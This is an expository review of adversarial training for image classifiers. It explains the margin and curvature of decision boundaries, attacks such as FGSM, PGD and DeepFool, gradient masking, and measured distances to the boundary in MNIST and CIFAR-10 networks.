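# Adversarial training and the geometry of decision boundaries: margin and curvature in robust neural networks

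## Adversarial perturbations, decision boundaries, margin and curvature

Adversarial training is a method for making classifiers, especially neural networks that label images, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm makes the small change to each input that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered inputs. The resulting classifiers have decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the predicted label changes, that lie farther from the data than those of ordinary classifiers. Near the data, both the boundaries and the loss, the quantity that training minimises, also curve less.

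Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, treat the larger distance as more or less expected, since robustness amounts to keeping the boundary away from the data, and find the flattening more interesting. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, observed the larger distance on two datasets of small greyscale images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured both changes in networks trained on small colour photographs.

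### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of $C$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_c e^{f_c}$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true label. It is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

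Two classes $i$ and $j$ tie where $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$. The decision boundary consists of the points where two classes tie for the highest score. At other ties, a third class scores higher, so the label does not change. For an input of $D$ numbers, the boundary is a surface of dimension $D-1$.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. Two norms are commonly used to measure its size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size the attacker is allowed in the chosen norm.

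A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is stated. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 when the values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by this amount has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Paiton and colleagues studied networks trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That budget allows a change of about 0.009 to every value, a little over two brightness steps, or a change of half the full range to a single value.

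Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument for a linear score $w^\top x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score increases by $\epsilon m n$, which is about $96m$ for the CIFAR-10 image. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the score typically changes by only about $1.7m$. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

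### The training objective and three attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. With the weights fixed, the attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The trainer then solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, an attack perturbs each batch of images, and the optimiser then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as it would on ordinary data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so every version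 of adversarial training depends on an approximate attack.

The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget would increase it more than the one produced by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For real networks, the FGSM perturbation is a rough approximation of the worst case. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

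Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one, recomputing the gradient before each step. Each step has size $\alpha$ and follows the sign of the gradient. If a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed perturbation. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and repeating it from different starting points gives more chances to find a high loss.

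*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, with no limit on its size. The method starts from the two-class linear case $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the sign of $f$ gives the label and the shortest perturbation to the boundary is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. For a network, the algorithm replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may not find the shortest perturbation.

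DeepFool still finds much smaller perturbations than FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average DeepFool perturbation had 2.3 per cent of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 12 per cent for FGSM. Some of that gap comes from the choice of norm, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when perturbations are measured in $\ell_2$.

### Margin

The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance in input space to the nearest decision boundary, or equivalently the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. A point withstands every perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ exactly when its margin, measured in the same norm, is larger than $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy, the share of test points that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, is therefore the share that it gets right with a margin above $\epsilon$.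 The average margin summarizes the distribution of these margins without reference to an attacker's budget.

Machine-learning papers also use "margin" for the difference between the top two logits, which is another quantity. In a linear classifier the two have a simple relation: the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary between the true class $y$ and a rival $k$ is

$$\frac{|f_y(x) - f_k(x)|}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

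Multiplying all the weights and offsets by ten makes both the logit difference and the denominator ten times larger, so the distance to the boundary does not change. In a deep network, the gradients of the logits replace $w_y$ and $w_k$, and the formula holds only approximately, near the point where the gradients are computed. A large logit difference is evidence that an input is far from the boundary only if the logits do not also change steeply.

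### Gradient and Hessian

Consider a loss that depends on just two input values, $u$ and $v$:

$$\ell(u,v) = 0.3 + u + v + 5u^2$$

Suppose the data point is at $(0,0)$ and the label flips when the loss reaches 0.7 (with two classes and cross-entropy, the true threshold is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$). The gradient consists of the slopes of the loss along $u$ and $v$, and at the data point it is $(1,1)$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Its only non-zero entry here is 10, from the $5u^2$ term. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector, so the curvature is 10 along $u$ and 0 along $v$.

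A step of 0.2 along $v$ raises the loss by 0.2, as expected from the slope. The same step along $u$ raises it by 0.4, which flips the label. The curvature term $5u^2$ also shortens the margin, the distance to the nearest boundary point, from 0.28 to about 0.19.

For a general input the corresponding approximation, for a small perturbation $r$, is

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

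For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian $H$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with 3,072 eigenvalues. The curvature profile is the sorted list of these eigenvalues, averaged over data points. The local linearity measure summarises the same behaviour as the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and its linear approximation. In the two-variable example, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, that gap is $5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.2$.

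### Three meanings of "flat"

Papers on robustness use "flat" for a loss that is nearly linear in the input, for a boundary that is nearly a plane, and for a loss that hardly changes when the weights do.

A loss that is nearly linear in the input has Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. Calling such a loss "flat" is slightly misleading, because it can still be steep. For example, the loss $0.3 + 10u + 10v$ has no curvature, yet its margin at the origin is only 0.03. The difference between slope and curvature helps explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss more linear near the data and argued that this is a source of robustness. Both can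 be right, because the older argument is about many small slopes that add up, while the newer one is about curvature when the slope stays the same.

A boundary that is nearly a plane has small principal curvatures, which measure how sharply a surface bends in each direction along itself. Boundary curvature is related to loss curvature but differs from it. Removing $v$ from the example leaves $0.3 + u + 5u^2$, and the loss is as curved as before, but the boundary nearest the data point becomes the straight line $u = 0.2$. As Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues remark, how easily an attacker can fool the classifier at a given point depends on the distance to the boundary. The boundary's shape alone does not determine this. Researchers observe a link between curvature and vulnerability in neural networks, but classifiers in general need not show it.

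Flatness in the weights describes how the loss changes when the weights move and the input stays fixed. A flat minimum is a set of weights around which the loss barely rises. The idea comes from research on why networks do well on new data, but it may also be connected to robustness. In a linear model, a change to the input alters the score just as some change to the weights would, and there is also evidence of an association in trained networks. According to *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the weights instead of the inputs, can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many adversarially trained networks and found that those whose adversarial loss changed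 least under weight perturbations also tended to be more robust on new images.

But this measure depends on the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network's weights, the largest eigenvalue of its weight Hessian fell from 1,990 to 505 under one scaling and rose to 7,936 under another, with no effect on robustness. Their own flatness measure corrects for scale. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that weight flatness guarantees robustness only in a small neighbourhood of each point, and observed that adversarial examples often lie in broad flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

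Even the local guarantee can fail. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample with three training points that share the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. At the best weights, the three gradients average to zero but none of them is zero, and the certificate that Walter and colleagues derived leaves out each point's gradient. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, it certifies every perturbation up to about 0.03, but a perturbation of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0023.

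The finding that adversarially trained networks have lower curvature refers to the loss as a function of the input and to the decision boundary in input space. Results on flat minima concern the loss as a function of the weights, so they neither establish nor refute this finding.

### Gradient masking and the choice of attack

Most attacks follow the input gradient. In gradient masking, that gradient is useless, so the attack fails and the network looks robust, although its boundary may be as close to the data as ever. Simply rescaling the logits can cause this. If the top two logits for a correctly classified image differ by 2, multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the difference to 200 without changing the margin. Softmax then gives every wrong class a probability of $e^{-200}$ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is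 exactly zero and FGSM returns the original image. The computed loss also has no curvature there, so a flat-looking loss is not by itself evidence of robustness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which made them look more robust than they were. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some randomised the input, and some ran such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues judged that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask its gradients, which is one reason its geometry is worth studying. They also listed symptoms of masking, which include a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, random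 search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and an attack with an unlimited budget failing to bring accuracy down to zero.

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, even without gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 38 per cent against FGSM, 11 per cent against DeepFool and 0.2 per cent against PGD with 20 steps. FGSM takes a single straight step, which works poorly on a curved loss, so the apparent robustness of 38 per cent was a product of curvature.

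Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger one might succeed where it failed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the common remedy, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A point counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of these attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

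AutoAttack is still widely used, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but it does not always find the worst case. For each defence, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best estimate of robust accuracy from any attack so far. The leaderboard had more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it as a testbed.

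## Robust optimisation and boundary geometry: how the two research lines relate

The finding that adversarially trained networks have larger margins and flatter boundaries comes from two lines of research. Mądry and colleagues, at MIT, fixed the size of the perturbation and asked how much an attacker could increase the loss. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, then at EPFL, set no limit on the size and asked how far away the nearest boundary was and what shape it had. The two questions are closely related, but some published answers seem to contradict each other.

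### A fixed budget and the worst-case loss

The min-max objective has a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It is attractive because a low value guarantees a degree of robustness. When the cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.69, the true class has more than half of the probability. If the highest loss within the perturbation budget stays below log 2 at a data point, no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label there. The average worst-case loss also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If it is 0.1, the worst-case loss can reach log 2 on at most about 14 per cent of points, so robust accuracy is at least about 86 per cent.

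The guarantee requires the true maximum, but an attack only finds a lower bound on it. Earlier researchers had considered the inner problem intractable and replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the $\ell_\infty$ budget around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the latter.

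The maxima were far apart, at about the same distance as two random points within the budget, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly perpendicular. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell by a constant factor towards the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

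For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, which implies that if a perturbation attains the maximum loss, a small step down the weight gradient computed at that perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for these networks. The practical evidence for the approach is that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

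They also found that robust classification takes larger networks. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, they began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, they compared a simple residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider:

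| Network and training | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Simple, trained on PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD examples, the extra width added 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under attack. This supports the claim that small networks lose ordinary accuracy when trained to be robust more strongly than the claim that extra width makes networks much more robust.

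### The smallest perturbation and the shape of the boundary

Research on boundary geometry built on DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary by comparing it with the amount of random noise a classifier can withstand. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives the relationship first for flat boundaries. Suppose the boundary is at distance $r$ from an image with $d$ input values. Only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of a random step points towards the boundary, so random noise needs a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,r$ to cross it. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The same factor separates worst-case from random changes in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues.

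An attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, falls between these extremes and needs a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. If $m$ is 1 per cent of $d$, this is only about ten times the length of the smallest unrestricted perturbation.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule still holds, up to constants, for a curved boundary if its curvature times $r$ is below roughly $0.2\,m/d$. They then tested it on four combinations of network and dataset, using subspaces with as little as 1 per cent of the input dimension. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, which they took as a sign that the boundaries have little curvature. This evidence is indirect, because the rule might also hold without low curvature. They also examined two-dimensional sections of the boundary, but did not estimate its curvature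 in all directions.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change the predicted label of most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and, whenever the current perturbation fails to change a label, adds the smallest extra change that moves that image to the decision boundary. It then projects the total back within the size limit. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, perturbations of at most 10 brightness levels changed the predicted label of 78 to 94 per cent of validation images, depending on the network.

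Such perturbations can exist only if the boundaries near different images have something in common. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these perturbations from many images and found that most of them lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. On one network, a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace built this way fooled nearly 38 per cent of new images. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled 10 per cent, and the universal perturbation fooled 85 per cent.

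The shared orientation explains only part of this. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares a flat and a curved model of the boundary, with every image's margin set to 1. If the boundary is flat and its normals lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, there is a universal perturbation of length about $\sqrt{m}$, provided the attacker may either add or subtract it. For deep networks, $m$ is too large for this result to explain the small universal perturbations found in practice.

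In the curved model, the boundary bends around each image along shared directions, so a step in one of those directions reaches it sooner. If the curvature is at least $\kappa$ along most directions in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists for nearly all but a share $\delta$ of images, with length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

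With $\kappa = 0.01$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 34. Random noise at a flat boundary would need a length of about 400 for an ImageNet image.

A boundary can be flat enough for the random-noise rule to hold and still curved enough for universal perturbations to exist if its curvature is confined to a few directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this pattern in two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. At the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images, most principal curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. The most curved directions, extracted from 100 training images, were also directions of unusually high curvature near unseen images. Adversarial perturbations can exploit these directions, but random noise has only a small component along them.

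### Robust accuracy and margin

If misclassified points count as having a margin $M$ of zero, robust accuracy $R(\epsilon)$ and the average margin are closely linked:

$$R(\epsilon) = P(M > \epsilon), \qquad \mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^\infty R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

In the second equation, the average margin is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Papers in the Mądry line usually report one point on this curve, while those in the geometric line report something close to the area. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues present these two measures as alternative definitions of robustness, but their average distance also includes misclassified points, for which a larger distance is no advantage.

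Average margin and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. Suppose two networks classify the same five points correctly, network A with margins 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and network B with margins 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.1 and 0.1. A has the larger average margin, 0.44 against 0.37, but B has the higher robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, 60% against 40%.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
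|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0% |

Training at a fixed budget can produce margins like those of B, because the objective does not include perturbations beyond that budget. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a budget of 0.3, stayed accurate up to that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it. Neither an average margin nor robust accuracy at 0.3 alone would show this drop.

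The translation also requires both sides to use the same norm, but DeepFool results are mostly in $\ell_2$ and those of Mądry and colleagues mostly in $\ell_\infty$. Either attack can miss adversarial perturbations, so DeepFool tends to overestimate margins and PGD tends to overestimate robust accuracy.

### A more complicated boundary that is locally flatter

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust boundary may have to be much more complicated than an ordinary one. They illustrated this with a set of points that a straight line can separate. If a square is drawn around each point to represent the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a winding boundary can pass between them. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial training made the boundary near the data flatter.

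The drawing compares a robust boundary with the simplest one that separates the clean data, but ordinary networks do not learn that simplest boundary. A linear classifier's regions are always convex, so any mixture of two images from the same region stays in it. Fawzi and colleagues found that in ordinary ImageNet networks, such mixtures left the region about 20 per cent of the time. Adversarial training can therefore flatten an ordinary network's boundary and still leave it far from linear.

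The two claims also concern different scales. A boundary can be almost flat within the perturbation budget around each data point and still turn many times between those points, and such a boundary could require a large network. The capacity experiments are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because they measured accuracy and not the shape of the boundary.

A larger network can still learn a simple way to be robust. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters applied thresholds to the brightness of each pixel, which removes small changes to dark pixels. An ordinary network could in principle have learned the same thresholds, but its training did not reward them.

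### Linearity as a cause of vulnerability

Goodfellow and colleagues supported their claim that networks are too linear by pointing out that linear models are also vulnerable, which extreme non-linearity cannot explain. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.25, the worst possible for this model at that size, raised the error to 99 per cent.

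They also tested two other models on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a linear softmax classifier misclassified one of these examples too, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, did so 54.3 per cent of the time. This suggests that deep networks and linear models share some weaknesses.

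But linearity does not fix how robust a model is. For logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst-case loss within an $\ell_\infty$ budget has a closed form:

$$\log\!\big(1 + \exp(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big)$$

For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$, the $\ell_\infty$ margin of a correctly classified point is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training can raise this margin by choosing different weights, but the score is linear before and after, so all of the gain comes from a smaller slope $\|w\|_1$ relative to the score.

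Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks had an advantage over linear models because deep networks can be almost constant near each training point and change in between. A function that is constant near a point has no slope or curvature there, so their preferred solution is linear within the perturbation budget and non-linear over long distances. This is consistent with the later finding that robust networks are locally more linear.

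The remaining disagreement is about what makes ordinary networks fragile. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explicitly rejected the linear explanation for universal perturbations and blamed large curvature instead. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported more direct evidence against the linear explanation. Networks built from piecewise linear units divide the input space into regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each one. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and moving in the FGSM direction crossed between regions more often than moving in a random one.

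This refutes exact linearity but is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, since a function can bend slightly at thousands of joins and remain almost straight. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that approximate linearity qualitatively matches the main observations, including how easily simple algorithms find adversarial examples. Arguments from high-dimensional geometry alone explain why such examples are everywhere but not why they are easy to find.

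The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with both causes. On the wide network with ordinary training, a single FGSM step cut accuracy from 95.2 to 32.7 per cent, so the gradient at the original image is enough to find much of the vulnerability. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, cut accuracy to 3.5 per cent. If the loss were exactly linear, recomputing the gradient would not have lowered accuracy further.

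### One maximum or many

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget and no entry of its gradient $g$ were zero, its only maximum would be at the FGSM perturbation, $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, which is a corner of the allowed region. PGD would reach this corner from every starting point, in at most 8 steps for a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Mądry and colleagues instead found many separate maxima, so the loss is not exactly linear. The loss also dips between these maxima, whereas a linear function is constant along a line between two points of equal value.

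A little curvature is enough to produce many local maxima. Suppose each input value contributes $g_i\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta_i^2$ to the loss, with positive curvature $h$. If $|g_i| > h\epsilon$, the contribution has one maximum within the budget. If $|g_i| < h\epsilon$, both $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are local maxima, and PGD ends at one or the other depending on where it starts. With $k$ such input values, there are $2^k$ local maxima.

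The same example shows how distant maxima can have similar losses. If there are 3,072 input values, each with $g_i = 0.1\,h\epsilon$, then from a random start each value has a 55 per cent chance of moving to the better end. Two runs end at perturbations about 89 degrees apart, but their increases in loss typically differ from the average by less than 0.4 per cent, because thousands of small differences cancel.

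However, the best corner raises the loss by 18 per cent more than the average run, and 100,000 random restarts would have practically no chance of finding it. Tightly clustered losses are therefore weak evidence that PGD has come close to the true maximum. The example is too simple to represent a real network, because a single FGSM step from the original image would find the best corner. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD reached higher losses than FGSM. The stronger evidence for PGD is that networks trained against it also withstood other attacks.

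Whether a robust network has fewer maxima depends on its slopes as well as its curvature. Mądry and colleagues reported clustered losses for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, but did not say which they used to measure the distances and angles between maxima. An indirect comparison is the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD. On the wide network, this gap was 29 points after ordinary training and 10 points after training on PGD, so the loss had probably become more linear within the perturbation budget, but not exactly linear.

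### Where the two lines meet in practice

The geometric line of research had its own form of adversarial training from the beginning. In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained existing networks for five more epochs, using only DeepFool examples. The average distance to the boundary, relative to the size of the image, rose by about 50 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent for one CIFAR-10 network. Training on FGSM examples could reduce this distance. They suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling the DeepFool perturbations also made the resulting network less robust. Some of the enlarged perturbations made a 1 actually look like a 7.

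Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues brought the two lines together in their 2018 curvature paper. They again fine-tuned ordinary networks on DeepFool examples, for 20 passes on CIFAR-10, and compared the loss and boundary before and after. They chose fine-tuning over training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. But they tested the result as Mądry and colleagues had, with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget. With a budget of 4 brightness levels, the fine-tuned network was 61.0 per cent accurate against FGSM and 56.9 per cent accurate against 20-step PGD. The small gap is consistent with a nearly linear loss.

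These networks never trained against a fixed budget, so their lower curvature does not by itself show that PGD training has the same effect. The paper also tested the reverse relationship by penalising curvature directly and comparing robust accuracy with that of PGD training at a budget of 8. The penalised networks came within 4 to 7 points of PGD training. The PGD figures are identical to those Mądry and colleagues had published for their simple and wide networks, so the comparison was probably with published results rather than with networks trained under the same conditions.

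## Measured distances from data points to the decision boundary

Adversarial training has increased the average distance from images to the decision boundary in networks of very different sizes. Researchers could compute this distance almost exactly in a tiny digit classifier, but could only estimate it with attacks in the large networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Upper bounds and exact distances

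Nearly all published margins for deep networks are upper bounds, because the attack used to measure them may have missed a closer part of the boundary. Comparing two networks still makes sense if the attack overestimates both margins by a similar factor, but a training method that only made the closest part of the boundary harder for the attack to find would also appear to enlarge the margin.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They started from the distance found by a strong iterative attack and used binary search to locate the true minimum to within 0.001. Because the method is very slow, they used only ten images and an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden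 neurons. For each image they looked for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation leading to each of the nine wrong labels, both after ordinary training and after the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

The search finished on both networks for 35 of the 90 pairs of image and wrong label. For these pairs, the true distance averaged 0.039 after ordinary training and 0.165 after adversarial training, or 4.2 times as much. On average, the true distance was shorter than the one the attack found by 12 per cent on the ordinary network and 11 per cent on the adversarially trained one, so the attack's distances did not overstate the gain.

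The 35 pairs are a biased sample, because on the ordinary network the search finished mostly where the boundary was close. Using the best distance found for each unfinished search gives averages of 0.061 and 0.203 over all 90 pairs, a ratio of 3.3.

Attacks can overestimate the distance by much more on individual images. Carlini and colleagues often found true distances 30 or 40 per cent shorter than those the attack had found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction. On 7 of the 35 pairs, adversarial training had brought the boundary closer, by 13 per cent on average. This does not necessarily mean those images had smaller margins, since an image's margin is the shortest of its nine distances.

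Single-step attacks are less suitable for measuring distance. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) found that after very long training, many points far from the boundary had gradients that the computer rounded to zero, which made FGSM, a single-step attack, much less effective. They measure how much boundary a region contains, rather than the distance from each point to the boundary. They sample points from the region and use an attack to estimate the share within a small distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume. Their experiments compared networks with different rates of dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and did not include adversarial training.

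### Margins over the course of training

Mickisch and colleagues, in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked how margins change during training. After each epoch, they ran DeepFool in both norms on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

In ordinary training, the average margin was very small at the start, jumped during the first epoch and then declined. It kept declining even after the error rates had almost stopped changing. Training and test images had similar margins throughout.

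The adversarial training experiments covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with half of the images in each batch replaced by $\ell_\infty$ PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin still declined after the first epoch, but later and much less than in ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average $\ell_2$ margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. Training on $\ell_\infty$ examples did not guarantee this gain, since an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.3 guarantees an $\ell_2$ margin of only 0.3. The paper presents most of its other margins as curves, without numbers.

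Overfitting does not explain why the margins shrank during ordinary training, because the test error was falling at the same time. The networks were also large enough for larger margins, because the same architectures had them after adversarial training.

Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both training methods. During adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, the average $\ell_\infty$ margin of the misclassified images shrank. The boundary has to approach a misclassified image before it can cross it and correct the predicted label, so this decrease is not a loss of robustness. An average over all images therefore combines the distances of correctly classified images, which should be large, with those of misclassified images, which should be small.

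### Minimum margin, average margin and thickness

The average margin also declines in a model whose margins have an exact formula, so the decline is not an artefact of DeepFool. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a logistic regression to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. The average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The minimum margin, that of the training image closest to the boundary, kept rising. This rise is expected in theory, because when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the one with the largest minimum margin.

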